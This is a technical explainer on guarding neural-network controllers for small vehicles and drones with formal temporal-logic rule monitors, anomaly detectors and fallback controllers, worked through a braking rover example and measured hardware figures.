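# Combining formal safety rules with learned anomaly detectors on small, time-critical hardware

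## Why a neural-network controller needs both a rule and a detector

A neural-network controller is a program that learns from training data how to turn sensor readings into commands for a machine's motors, brakes or valves. Such controllers fly drones and drive small vehicles. Where a mistake could hurt somebody, engineers often add simpler devices that monitor the network and can overrule it. One checks an exact, written safety rule, and another, also learned from data, scores how unusual the current sensor readings are. Both have to work in milliseconds, often on a processor that draws less than a watt.

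### The control loop and a small rover

A controller repeatedly reads the sensors, computes a command and sends it to the motors. The time between commands, called the *control period*, is fixed. A correct command that arrives late is still a fault, because the machine keeps executing the previous command until the new one arrives.

Suppose, for example, that a small rover is driving at 2 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. A program estimates the distance to the obstacle from the images of a forward-facing camera, and wheel sensors measure the speed. A neural network uses the images and the speed to choose the acceleration, which can be as high as 2 m/s². The brakes slow the rover at 4 m/s². The network issues a command every control period of 50 ms, during which the rover travels 0.1 m at 2 m/s. The rover must always stay at least 0.3 m from the obstacle.

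Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *b* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*b*), which here is 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m. With the 0.3 m gap included, the brakes must take effect by the time the obstacle is 0.8 m away. Any practical threshold must be larger, because the rover keeps moving between commands and the network may be speeding it up.

### What testing and verification leave open

Testing covers a finite number of runs, so it cannot show that a controller's failures are extremely rare. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) cites the standard for commercial aircraft, where an unacceptable failure must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Few rovers face that standard, but a single vehicle would need more than 100,000 years to log a billion hours of testing.

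Engineers also learn most from a test about the conditions it covered. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. By a strict standard of accuracy, the network erred on 20% of clean test images. Heavy simulated fog raised the error rate to 29%, heavy defocus to 62%, and heavy sensor noise, such as a failing camera might produce, to 82%. Statisticians call such a statistical difference between operating data and training data *distribution shift*.

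A formal verifier takes a network, a set of possible inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as an open problem, and the competition allows tools up to six hours per set of problems on large cloud machines. According to the paper, many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real processors round. This matters on small chips because a network converted to 8-bit integers computes a slightly different function from the original and needs its own proof.

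To prove that the rover stops in time, a verifier has to reason about the network and the vehicle's motion together over many steps, so a proof about the network alone is not enough. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a tool that handles 10 of 12 standard problems of this type, more than any other tool tested. The safety requirement actually holds in eight of the 12, and the tool proved six of those, failing on a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. The longest problems run for 50 steps, which for the rover would be two and a half seconds of driving. The controllers in these problems also receive the exact state of the system, whereas the rover's network receives pictures.

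A neural-network controller can also respond too late. Swami and Chougule (2026), in *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems*, timed a small image-recognition network on a Jetson Orin Nano, a compact computer with a graphics processor. A run on the graphics processor took 1.2 ms on average. When another program competed for memory, the average rose to 1.5 ms and the slowest of 2,000 runs took 6.8 ms. On the same board's ordinary processor, the average was 171 ms and the slowest run, again under memory load, took 265 ms. The graphics processor would be fast enough for the rover. With the ordinary processor, the rover would routinely miss its 50 ms deadline, and in 265 ms it would travel 0.53 m, which is more than its braking distance. On a machine with a 5 ms period, the graphics processor's delays would be easier to miss, because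 the average is well within the limit and only an occasional command comes late.

A designer needs the *worst-case execution time*, an upper bound on how long the code can take on the given hardware. Neither the slowest observed run nor a percentile provides that bound. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for in-car computers, scores systems by the time within which 99.9% of runs finish. This is stricter than an average, but the rover issues a thousand commands every 50 seconds, so it could still miss a deadline set at that time about once every 50 seconds.

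A log written by the computer under test is weak evidence that it met its deadlines. In three further runs, Swami and Chougule had the board write heavily to storage. Its software logged all 100 computations each time, but some or all of the electrical pulses that should have marked them were missing from an external instrument's recording. They could not establish the cause, and the recording equipment may have been partly at fault.

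*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that design, testing and verification inevitably leave a gap that something must guard while the machine runs.

### The supervisors and the fallback

A *specification* is a safety requirement written in a formal language, precise enough for a program to decide whether recorded or live behaviour satisfies it. The rover's specification is that the distance to the obstacle is always at least 0.3 m. A *rule monitor* is a small program or circuit that checks the specification while the system runs. Timing requirements can also be written as rules, such as "a new command arrives every 50 ms", which a simple timer can check.

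An *anomaly detector* is a model fitted to normal data that scores how unusual each new input is and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Some detectors compare a few image statistics with their usual ranges, and others are neural networks.

An alarm is useful only if the system can respond to it. The *fallback controller* is a simple controller, verified in advance, that brings the system to a safe state or keeps it in one. On the rover, it applies full brakes until the wheels stop. *Takeover* is the moment when control passes from the neural network to the fallback controller. Engineers call this arrangement of a trusted monitor and fallback around an untrusted controller *runtime assurance*. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture.

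The untrusted controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues open with the example of an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, whose student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The recovery did not depend on why the jet was diving. This independence is also useful with neural networks, because the safety proof concerns the monitor and the fallback, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

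The fallback controller has to take over before the rover breaks its specification. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything and so still meets the rule, but can no longer brake in time. The monitor therefore has to check whether the system is still in the *recoverable set*, all states from which the fallback controller can keep it safe. At 2 m/s and 0.7 m from the obstacle, the rover satisfies its specification but has already left that set.

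### What the rule monitor cannot see

Suppose the rover is in a well-lit corridor like the ones in its training data, and the network fails to slow down for a box. The images are ordinary, so the anomaly detector raises no alarm. The rule monitor reads a distance of 1.0 m and a speed of 2 m/s. Braking takes 0.5 m and the gap takes 0.3 m, which leaves 0.2 m, the distance the rover covers in two control periods. The monitor triggers takeover and the rover stops in time. Only the rule catches this failure, and it doesn't depend on how the network works.

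If the rover meets a descending staircase instead of the box, it can drive off the top step without breaking its rule, because the specification covers obstacles ahead but not the floor. Dario and colleagues describe rule monitors as effective where engineers can measure the relevant states and can identify and formalise the hazards. Those conditions are harder to meet with cameras, since a rule about pixels would mean little. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) treats writing formal specifications over what a perception network has learned as an open challenge.

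The other weakness is that the rule does not check its inputs. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) notes that safety rules concern distances and speeds, whereas a vision-based monitor has only images. A program must estimate those distances and speeds from the images, and any error in the estimates carries over into the rule's verdict. If the camera-based estimate puts the obstacle 0.3 m too far away, the rover brakes 0.3 m too late and comes to rest touching it.

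Fog is a good way to produce such an error. In the standard model, which *FogDrive* (2026) uses for its synthetic road scenes, light from an object fades with distance *d* as e^(−β*d*), where β grows with the density of the fog, and scattered light fills in the rest of the image. Visibility is the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. In dense road fog, with a visibility of 50 m, an object 1 m away therefore loses only 6% of its contrast, which would hardly affect a small rover. "Fog" at the rover's scale has to mean something thicker, such as steam or smoke with a visibility of 3 m, in which an object 1 m away keeps 37% of its contrast.

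Suppose the estimate is now 1.8 m when the obstacle is 0.8 m away. The rule monitor computes a comfortable margin of a metre, so it does nothing. If the error stays constant, the rover hits the obstacle while the estimate is still 1.0 m. The anomaly detector raises the alarm because the pale, flat image it receives is unlike anything in its normal data.

It is less clear how often fog pushes an estimate in this dangerous direction. In daylight tests for a small autonomous race car, *A Modular Architecture Design for Autonomous Driving Racing in Controlled Environments* (2025) reports a median distance error of 0.5 m at 7 m, but the camera tended to place objects too near, which is the safer error. Haze could well reverse this bias, because a washed-out look is a cue that an object is far away. Fog may also prevent the software from detecting the obstacle at all, and then a rule about the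 distance to it has nothing to check. *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) reports that, in simulated fog, an object detector's confidence from colour images fell to zero at medium and long range in every scene but one.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the US road-safety regulator's inquiry into nine crashes, one of them fatal, of Teslas running the company's camera-only driver assistance. The cars had software meant to detect when the cameras could no longer see properly. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that this software missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. By Tesla's own analysis, a later version might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA has since upgraded the investigation, and in a letter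 of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asked how much time passes between an obscurity coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the disengagement. A detector helps only if it fires early enough for the fallback, here a human driver, to act.

### What the anomaly detector cannot see

An anomaly score doesn't indicate where an obstacle is. In the same steam, the rover's detector returns much the same score whether the way is clear for 20 m or blocked at 0.8 m. It will also flag a new carpet. Unfamiliarity is at best what Dario and colleagues call "a rough proxy" for the network's errors, since a network may handle unfamiliar data well and fail on familiar data.

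Their runway experiment measured both *false alarms*, when the detector raises an alarm though nothing dangerous is happening, and *misses*, when it stays silent though something dangerous is. The detector compared four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, with the ranges found in training. In the heaviest fog, it cut the share of images with an undetected network error from 29% to 1%, but it also raised false alarms on 67% of all images, which was 94% of those the network had read correctly. With a frosted-glass blur of medium strength, the network erred on 39% of images and the detector missed most of these errors, catching only 6 of the 39 percentage points, presumably because the blur left the four properties within their usual ranges.

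The same experiment offers some direct evidence for using both a rule and a detector. It ran the detector alongside a rule that checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude lay within the normal approach path. This rule described operating conditions rather than a safety limit like the rover's, but it was exact and written down. On the uncorrupted test images, where the network erred 20.2% of the time, the rule alone caught 4.6 percentage points of error and the detector alone caught 4.1. Together they caught 7.4, so they were mostly catching different errors. However, the pair also needlessly rejected 27.5% of all images and still let errors through on 12.7%. The rule could not detect fog or noise that the experimenters added to the images, because the aircraft's recorded position had not changed.

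Engineers can prove that a rule monitor evaluates its rule correctly, but a detector's alarm threshold is calibrated from data. Zheng and colleagues write that such thresholds count as empirical evidence and "do not constitute formal guarantees".

### What "constrained hardware" means

Small controllers run on three broad classes of hardware. A *microcontroller* is a single chip that holds a processor and its memory and usually runs one program with little or no operating system. A *single-board computer* is a complete small computer that commonly runs Linux. An *FPGA* (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose logic the designer configures into a custom circuit, which can perform many operations at once. The figures below are typical orders of magnitude, and some products fall outside them.

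| | Working memory | Clock speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | 64 KB to 1 MB | 50 to 500 MHz | 0.01 to 0.5 W |
| Single-board computer | 1 to 16 GB | 1 to 2.5 GHz, several cores | 3 to 25 W |
| Small or mid-sized FPGA | 0.1 to 5 MB on the chip | 50 to 300 MHz | 0.1 to 10 W |

Memory is often the first constraint. The image-recognition network that Swami and Chougule timed is small by current standards, yet its compiled file takes up 7.5 MB. One input image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours fills 150 KB, more than the entire working memory of many microcontrollers. The rover's braking rule needs only two numbers, one or two multiplications and a comparison. A microcontroller running at 100 MHz has five million clock cycles in each 50 ms period, so the rule monitor can run on almost any chip, while an anomaly detector that processes images has to be designed to fit the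 chip's limits.

A single-board computer is the fastest of the three at general work, but its timing is less predictable because its operating system may interrupt the controller to run something else. *AEG* (2026) measures this effect on an AI accelerator chip. The time per network run varied by 0.03% of its mean without an operating system and by 0.63% with the manufacturer's usual software. Both variations are small compared with the jumps on the Jetson board, where other programs were competing for memory.

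## Turning a safety rule into a monitor with fixed time and memory

A rule monitor can check "the distance is at least 0.3 m" from the latest reading alone. But many safety requirements involve timing. For example, the rover should slow down soon after it comes close to an obstacle. To check this, the monitor has to store when the rover came close and how fast it has been going since. On a small chip, the designer needs to know in advance how much memory this takes and the longest time each check can take.

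### Writing the rules in temporal logic

*Temporal logic* adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". "Always", written □, requires a condition to hold at every moment, and "eventually", written ◇, requires it to hold at some moment. *Metric temporal logic* (MTL) adds time limits, so ◇[0, 1 s] means "at some moment within the next second". The basic statements of MTL are simply true or false. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) builds them from measured quantities, such as the rover's distance *d* from the obstacle in metres and its speed *v* in metres per second. Two rules for the rover are:

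- Gap rule: □ (*d* ≥ 0.3)
- Slow-down rule: □ (*d* < 1 → ◇[0, 1 s] *v* < 0.5)

The arrow means "if … then", so the slow-down rule requires that whenever the distance is below 1 m, the speed falls below 0.5 m/s within 1 s. Under full braking, the rover needs (2 − 0.5)/4 = 0.375 s to slow down this much, so the 1 s limit is realistic.

The monitor evaluates a formula at a moment *t*. □[*a*, *b*] φ holds at *t* if φ holds at every moment from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b*, and ◇[*a*, *b*] φ holds if φ holds at at least one of them. Both logics also have an "until" operator, φ U[*a*, *b*] ψ, which holds if ψ holds at some moment in the window and φ holds at every moment before that.

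### The robustness value

A true-or-false verdict gives no warning that the rover is about to break a rule. The *robustness value* is a number that is positive when the rover satisfies the rule and negative when it breaks it, and its size is the margin. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, give the standard definition, which works from the inside of a formula outwards:

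- The value of *f* > 0 is *f* itself, so "*v* < 0.5" has the value 0.5 − *v*.
- The value of "not φ" is the value of φ with its sign reversed.
- The value of "φ and ψ" is the smaller of the two values, and that of "φ or ψ" is the larger.
- The value of □ φ is the smallest value of φ in the window, and that of ◇ φ is the largest.
- For "φ until ψ", take each moment in the window, find the smaller of ψ's value there and φ's lowest value up to then, and keep the largest result.

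"If φ then ψ" is the same as "not φ, or ψ". At any moment, the value of the slow-down rule is therefore the larger of *d* − 1 and the highest value that 0.5 − *v* reaches in the next second. The outer □ then takes the smallest of these values over the whole drive.

In the following example, the rover approaches the obstacle at 0.6 m/s, brakes hard at 1.25 s and then stays at rest. The table lists every fifth sample.

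| Time (s) | *d* | *v* | Gap rule: *d* − 0.3 | *d* − 1 | Highest 0.5 − *v* in the next second | Slow-down rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.13 | −0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.68 | −0.02 | −0.1 | **−0.02** |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.53 | −0.17 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.6 | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.6 | 0.23 | −0.47 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.6 | 0.08 | −0.62 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
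| 1.50 | 0.335 | 0 | **0.035** | −0.665 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The smallest value in the gap rule's column is 0.035, so the rover keeps this rule with 3.5 cm to spare. It breaks the slow-down rule, whose smallest value is −0.02. If the obstacle had been 2 cm further away, the rover would barely have kept that rule too. The slow-down rule's values mix metres with metres per second, so a designer who wants to compare margins should first put the quantities on a common scale.

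*On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2014) illustrates the margin with a drone that must reach 600 feet within five minutes of a take-off command. With a minute left, a drone that is 10 feet short is less worrying than one that is 100 feet short, though neither has reached its target. The margin also indicates how much error the verdict can tolerate. If the gap rule is satisfied by only 3.5 cm, the verdict is unreliable when the camera-based estimate may be off by 0.3 m.

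### Updating the verdict at each sample

An *online* monitor updates its result as each sample arrives, without storing the whole drive. The algorithm of Deshmukh and colleagues arranges the formula as a *parse tree* and keeps a queue of recent values at every node. The slow-down rule's tree has □ at the top and an "or" below it. One branch of the "or" holds "the obstacle is not near" (*d* − 1), and the other holds ◇[0, 1 s] with "the rover is slow" (0.5 − *v*) below it.

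With a fixed control period, a simplified version needs only two buffers. At each sample, the monitor works up the tree:

1. It reads *d* and *v* and computes *d* − 1 and 0.5 − *v*.
2. It adds 0.5 − *v* to the ◇ operator's buffer and discards any value more than 1 s old.
3. It finds the largest value in that buffer. This is the result of ◇ for the moment one second ago, because the buffer now covers the whole second that followed.
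4. It fetches the value of *d* − 1 from one second ago, which it has kept in the other buffer, and takes the larger of the two. This is the slow-down rule's value for that moment.
5. It compares this value with the smallest one so far and keeps the smaller. If the result is negative, it raises an alarm.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong because the results from both branches must refer to the same moment. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one branch of an "or" delivers its results a step earlier than the other. Without a correction, the circuit would combine the left branch's result for moment 1 with the right branch's result for moment 0, and every later verdict would be wrong in the same way. The paper's compiler measures the delay of each branch and lengthens the shorter queue to match.

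The outer □ has no time limit, but it needs only the single number in step 5. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that several common patterns without time limits need only a fixed amount of memory. One of them, □◇ φ ("φ keeps happening"), needs no memory because its value is always that of the latest sample, but it is almost useless as a safety rule because it never sets a deadline.

### Memory and work per step

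A rule that looks *T* seconds ahead needs *T*/Δ + 1 samples, where Δ is the control period and the extra sample is there because both ends of the window count. A 1 s window with a 50 ms control period therefore needs 21 samples. The slow-down rule has two buffers of 21 four-byte numbers, which take up 168 bytes and fit easily even on a microcontroller with 64 KB of memory.

Nested time limits add up. The rule "settle within 1 s and then stay settled for 1 s" depends on the next 2 s of data and needs 41 samples. Faster sampling also takes more memory. A 10 s window at 1,000 samples per second needs 10,001 numbers, or 40 KB per buffer, which would take up most of the same microcontroller's memory.

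The simplest way to find the largest or smallest value in a window is to scan all of it at every step, which takes 20 comparisons for 21 samples. Deshmukh and colleagues use a faster method, due to Daniel Lemire. Suppose the monitor needs the smallest distance in the last second. It keeps a short queue of candidates, ordered from oldest to newest and also from smallest to largest. When a new reading arrives, the monitor removes every candidate at the back of the queue that is at least as large. Those candidates will leave the window before the new reading does, so they are no longer needed to find the minimum. The monitor then adds the new reading at the back and drops the front candidate if it has left the window. The front of the queue is the minimum. If the queue holds 0.80, 0.90 and 1.10 and the new reading is 0.85, the monitor deletes 1.10 and 0.90 and adds 0.85 after 0.80. To find maxima,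 it reverses the comparisons.

Each reading enters the queue once and leaves it once, so the average work per step stays the same however long the window is. But a single step may have to clear almost the whole queue, and the worst-case execution time has to allow for that. With 21 samples, a plain scan is arguably better because it always takes 20 comparisons.

Other algorithms scale less well. The method of Dokhanchi and colleagues keeps a table with one row for each part of the formula and one column for each sample in the window, and its worst-case running time grows with the square of the window length. On a desktop computer in 2014, a step took 2 to 9 ms with a window of 1,000 samples and 189 to 684 ms with 10,000. A newer processor would be faster, but the growth would be similar because it comes from the algorithm.

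### When the verdict comes too late

The slow-down rule's verdict can take up to a second to arrive. In the table, the rover breaks the rule at 0.25 s, but the monitor cannot confirm this until 1.25 s. The delay is much more serious if the rover crosses the 1 m mark at 2 m/s and doesn't brake. It then breaks the gap rule 0.35 s after crossing the mark and hits the obstacle after 0.5 s, half a second before the slow-down verdict is due.

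Deshmukh and colleagues handle incomplete data by computing the range of robustness values that are still possible. If the upper end of the range is negative, the system is certain to break the rule, and the monitor can raise the alarm early. The method gives no early alarm here because the rover might still stop, so the range at 0.25 s in the table runs from −0.02 to 0.5 and stays like that until the deadline. The calculation uses only the highest and lowest values each signal can take, so it allows for outcomes the brakes could never produce.

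Ulus (2026), in *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic Using Sequential Networks*, argues that a delayed verdict has practically no value when a controller must react to it, and so allows only rules about the past. The slow-down rule then becomes "it is never the case that the distance was below 1 m one second ago and the speed has been at least 0.5 m/s ever since." Exactly the same drives break this version, and the monitor can now give a definite answer about the present at every step. Rewriting a rule this way simplifies the monitor but does not make the alarm earlier, and in the example it still comes at 1.25 s.

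The monitor can be much simpler if a true-or-false verdict is enough. Ulus's monitors mark future samples instead of storing past ones. Whenever the rover is slow, the monitor marks the current sample and the next 20 as acceptable. If the rover is slow again at the next sample, the two marked stretches merge, so the monitor only has to remember where the last one ends. It is in effect a countdown timer that restarts each time the rover is slow, and it stores one number instead of a buffer of 21.

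The other half of the rule, "the distance was below 1 m exactly one second ago", can take more time and memory. If the reading flickers around 1 m, the monitor has to store many separate marks that it cannot merge. Ulus tested this worst case on a desktop processor with an input that was true at every other sample. The time per sample rose from 0.4 µs with a delay of 6 samples to 10.5 µs with a delay of 600. For two other, more ordinary types of rule, it stayed between about 0.25 and 0.4 µs, even when the window grew a hundredfold.

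A monitor can also keep the rule about the future and evaluate it on predicted states. In Dokhanchi and colleagues' method, a model of the system forecasts far enough ahead at every step to cover the rule's time limits. They compared the approaches on a detailed simulation of a car engine, whose air-fuel ratio may leave its normal range only briefly. The future version of the rule required the ratio to return within a second and then stay in range for a second. The past version required that, whenever the ratio was out of range, it had been in range for a full second at some point in the previous two seconds. Except at the beginning and end of a recording, the same behaviour satisfies both. Without a forecast, the future version checked only whether the ratio was currently in range and raised a false alarm after about 4 s, while the past version did not. They also proposed a mixed version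 that looks two seconds back and can use a forecast.

Even a crude forecast would help the rover. If the monitor assumes the rover will keep its current speed, it predicts a violation as soon as the rover crosses the 1 m mark at 2 m/s. The brakes must take effect by 0.8 m, so the rover still has time to stop. However, the alarm's accuracy depends on the forecast's, and Deshmukh and colleagues caution that nobody can formally trust a value based on predictions while the data are incomplete.

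It is safer to replace the forecast with the worst case. Slagel, White and colleagues do this in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* for a drone that follows another drone. Their monitor checks a condition on the current state that is stricter than the minimum gap and depends on the drones' possible speeds, the follower's braking deceleration and the longest time between two checks. They proved in PVS, a program for building and checking mathematical proofs, that the follower then always keeps the minimum gap, whatever the untrusted controller does. While working through the proof, they also found that the time between checks must not exceed the range of possible speeds divided by the deceleration. With the rover's figures, this limit would be 2/4 = 0.5 s, ten times its control period.

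On the rover, the corresponding condition is the braking rule, which checks that the rover is still in the recoverable set. It needs no buffer and gives an immediate result, so it is the better trigger for a takeover. Rules with time windows are more useful for faults that only show up over several samples, such as a sensor that delivers too few readings or two speed sensors that keep disagreeing.

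### Tools that generate monitors

Engineers can write a monitor for one short rule by hand. For longer lists of rules, they use tools that translate a specification into a program or a circuit.

NASA's *Copilot* is a language for describing data streams, built on Haskell, and it produces C code for embedded processors. *R2U2* is best known for checking MTL rules, including rules about the future, on an FPGA. Hebballi and colleagues describe how earlier FPGA monitors for MTL avoid being completely rebuilt when the rules change. The chip holds a fixed number of ready-made blocks for each logical operator, and engineers change the connections between them. The number of blocks of each kind limits which rules will fit.

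*RTLola* is also based on streams, and its rules can include arithmetic. *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2019) gives a specification for a drone whose satellite receiver should deliver ten positions per second. The monitor raises an alarm if fewer than nine arrive. It also calculates speed from successive positions and raises an alarm if this differs too much from the measured speed. Such a cross-check is hard to express in MTL, which has only true-or-false statements.

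RTLola excludes some rules by design. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) gives the example "every request must be granted within one second". If requests can arrive at any rate, a monitor has to store the arrival time of each one, and no fixed amount of memory is guaranteed to be enough. RTLola therefore evaluates time windows only at fixed intervals. It divides each window into sections one interval long and keeps one running result per section, such as a sum or a minimum. Computing the smallest distance in the last second, 20 times a second, requires storing 20 numbers, however many readings arrive. For an average, each section holds a sum and a count.

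The monitor loses some precision as a result. Suppose a barometer should deliver between 9 and 11 readings per second, and the monitor counts them once a second. If 3, 7, 7 and 3 readings arrive in successive half-seconds, the monitor counts 10 twice and raises no alarm, even though 14 readings arrived in the one second covering the middle two half-seconds. The rover largely avoids this problem because its samples arrive at a fixed rate.

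Baumeister and colleagues measured the benefit of an FPGA's parallel circuits using 512 independent rules. The parallel circuit responded within 3.77 µs, the limit of what they could measure, while a version that evaluated the rules one after another needed 43.83 µs. An FPGA monitor also doesn't use the controller's processor. However, development is slow. According to Schwenger, turning a specification into a working FPGA configuration usually takes more than 30 minutes, so developers test their rules in a software interpreter first.

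Hebballi and colleagues avoid this rebuilding step with a fixed circuit that reads its rule as data, much as a processor reads a program. The circuit consists of identical units that can each perform one of five operations ("and", "or", "not", "implies" and "pass the input on"), queues that hold "true", "false" or "maybe", and programmable connections. They designed it for *standard cells*, the ready-made gates used in ordinary chips, so that it could share a chip with a processor. The largest version handles 16 true-or-false inputs, 16 operators and time limits of up to 256 steps. The rover's 20-step limit would fit, but another circuit would have to make the comparisons "*d* < 1" and "*v* < 0.5" first. The design does not compute robustness values.

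### Measured size and speed

The size of an FPGA circuit is usually given in *lookup tables*, which each compute a small logical function, and *flip-flops*, which each store one bit.

| Monitor | Hardware | Size | Clock | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLola, drone rules (Baumeister and colleagues) | FPGA, 2019 | 3,685 lookup tables, 3,036 flip-flops | 100 MHz | 4.28 µs per event on average |
| RTLola, network traffic rules (Baumeister and colleagues) | FPGA, 2019 | 1,533 lookup tables, 1,905 flip-flops | 100 MHz | 3.2 µs per event on average |
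| RTLola, comparison of two speed sensors (Schwenger) | FPGA, 2020 | 10,700 lookup tables, 1,735 bits of memory | – | – |
| Reprogrammable MTL monitor (Hebballi and colleagues) | Standard cells, 32 nm, 2026 | 0.55 mm² | 1.25 GHz | 8 and 11 cycles for two rules on a smaller version |
| Reelay, Ulus's software library (Ulus) | Desktop processor, 2026 | – | 3.8 GHz | 0.25 to 0.4 µs per sample on average for two ordinary types of rule |

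The FPGA figures are from 2019 and 2020 and are mainly of historical interest. Even then, the drone monitor used only about a fifth of the lookup tables on a small board. It drew 0.12 W when idle and 1.62 W when processing data, which is more than a typical microcontroller draws in total. For a rover that issues 20 commands a second, software on a microcontroller uses less power. An FPGA makes more sense when events arrive every few microseconds or when the monitor needs its own hardware.

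The 2026 figures for the reprogrammable monitor come from design software and simulation, not from a manufactured chip. The monitor's area of 0.55 mm² would be about 0.13% of a typical 400 mm² processor. Loading a new rule took 41 clock cycles in the smaller simulated version, which would be about 33 nanoseconds at 1.25 GHz.

The monitor takes in one sample per cycle. Its delays for the two test rules are 8 and 11 cycles, but the rules look only one and three steps ahead, so the circuit itself adds seven or eight cycles. This is a few nanoseconds for a monitor that follows every instruction of a fast processor. If the rover advanced the same circuit once per control period, the added delay would be 350 to 400 ms, which is far too long. A designer would have to run the circuit's internal stages on a faster clock than the one used for sampling.

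All the delays in the table are averages or examples from particular runs, not worst-case execution times. RTLola's fixed structure makes a worst-case bound easier to derive because the compiler determines in advance which streams each event affects and in what order the monitor must evaluate them. The actual execution time still depends on the hardware.

### Proofs that the monitor is correct

A monitor with a bug can miss a violation, so a proof that it implements its rule is important. Schwenger describes a compiler that translates *Lola*, the simpler language from which RTLola developed, into the programming language Rust and adds annotations that let Viper, a program verifier, produce this proof. The annotations describe an imaginary memory that keeps every value since the start. It exists only for the proof and takes up no space in the finished program. Viper first proves that the monitor's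 small, fixed memory always matches the most recent part of the imaginary one, and then that the monitor raises an alarm exactly when the specification requires it.

In 2020, this proof covered Lola but not RTLola. Lola has no real-time windows, but a rule can refer to the value 20 steps earlier. Lola also assumes that all inputs arrive together, which is true of the rover because it reads its distance and speed once per control period.

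Several other proofs cover the method but not the finished monitor. Hebballi and colleagues prove that their units evaluate each MTL operator correctly, but they checked the generated circuit description by simulating it with several rules. Ulus proves that the update equations match the logic, but the Reelay library could still contain a programming error. The proof by Slagel and colleagues covers the switching condition and the overall arrangement of controllers, but not the code that evaluates the condition.

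Even a verified monitor can check the wrong rule. To find such mistakes, Schwenger recommends running the specification on recorded or simulated drives in which developers have marked every point where they expect an alarm. When the results differ from the marks, the cause is usually an error in the specification or a disagreement about what the requirement means.

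## Anomaly detectors that fit on small processors

An anomaly detector covers data for which nobody has written a rule, such as camera images, vibrations and motor currents. Its scoring function gives higher scores to more unusual inputs, and it raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. The scoring function uses nearly all of the memory and computing time, and the threshold determines how often the detector raises false alarms.

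### The z-score

The *z-score* is the number of standard deviations between a reading and its usual value:

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the reading *x* in normal data and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose the rover's motor normally draws 1.2 A on a level floor, with a standard deviation of 0.1 A. If a wheel jams and the current rises to 1.6 A, *z* is 4. The detector stores only μ and σ for each quantity and can update both with every new reading during training, so it never has to store the training data.

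Albaiz and Amsaad (2026), in *Fully Autonomous Z-Score—Based TinyML Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained MCUs*, monitored a mini-fridge using the electric current of its compressor. Their microcontroller computes five features, including the average current and the length of the compressor's running cycle, and averages the absolute values of their z-scores. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds 2.5, a threshold they chose by looking at the data. Scoring takes 20 to 40 µs, and the whole program needs 3.3 KB of working memory and 63 KB of storage. Over 14 days the program caught every fault they staged without a false alarm, but they tested only one fridge. The z-score missed the power cuts because the program only scores running cycles, but a written rule caught them by raising an alarm if the compressor stayed off for about an hour.

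Averaging z-scores across features can hide a fault. If one feature has a z-score of 10 and the other four have z-scores of 0, the average is 2 and there is no alarm. The survey *Real-Time Machine Learning for Embedded Anomaly Detection* (Benmachiche, Rais and Slimi, 2025) describes simple statistical detectors as fast, predictable and able to run in less than 10 KB of memory, but poor at finding complex patterns.

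### The Mahalanobis distance

The *Mahalanobis distance* *D* also takes into account how readings normally vary together:

*D*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)

The vector **x** holds the current readings and **μ** their means. The covariance matrix **Σ** records how much each reading varies and how closely each pair varies together. For two readings with z-scores *z*₁ and *z*₂ and a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

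*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the rover's motor current and its acceleration have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above normal, *D*² is 4.2, and the rover is probably just accelerating hard. If the current is two standard deviations above normal and the acceleration two below, *D*² is 80. The rover may be pushing against something, although neither reading is very unusual by itself.

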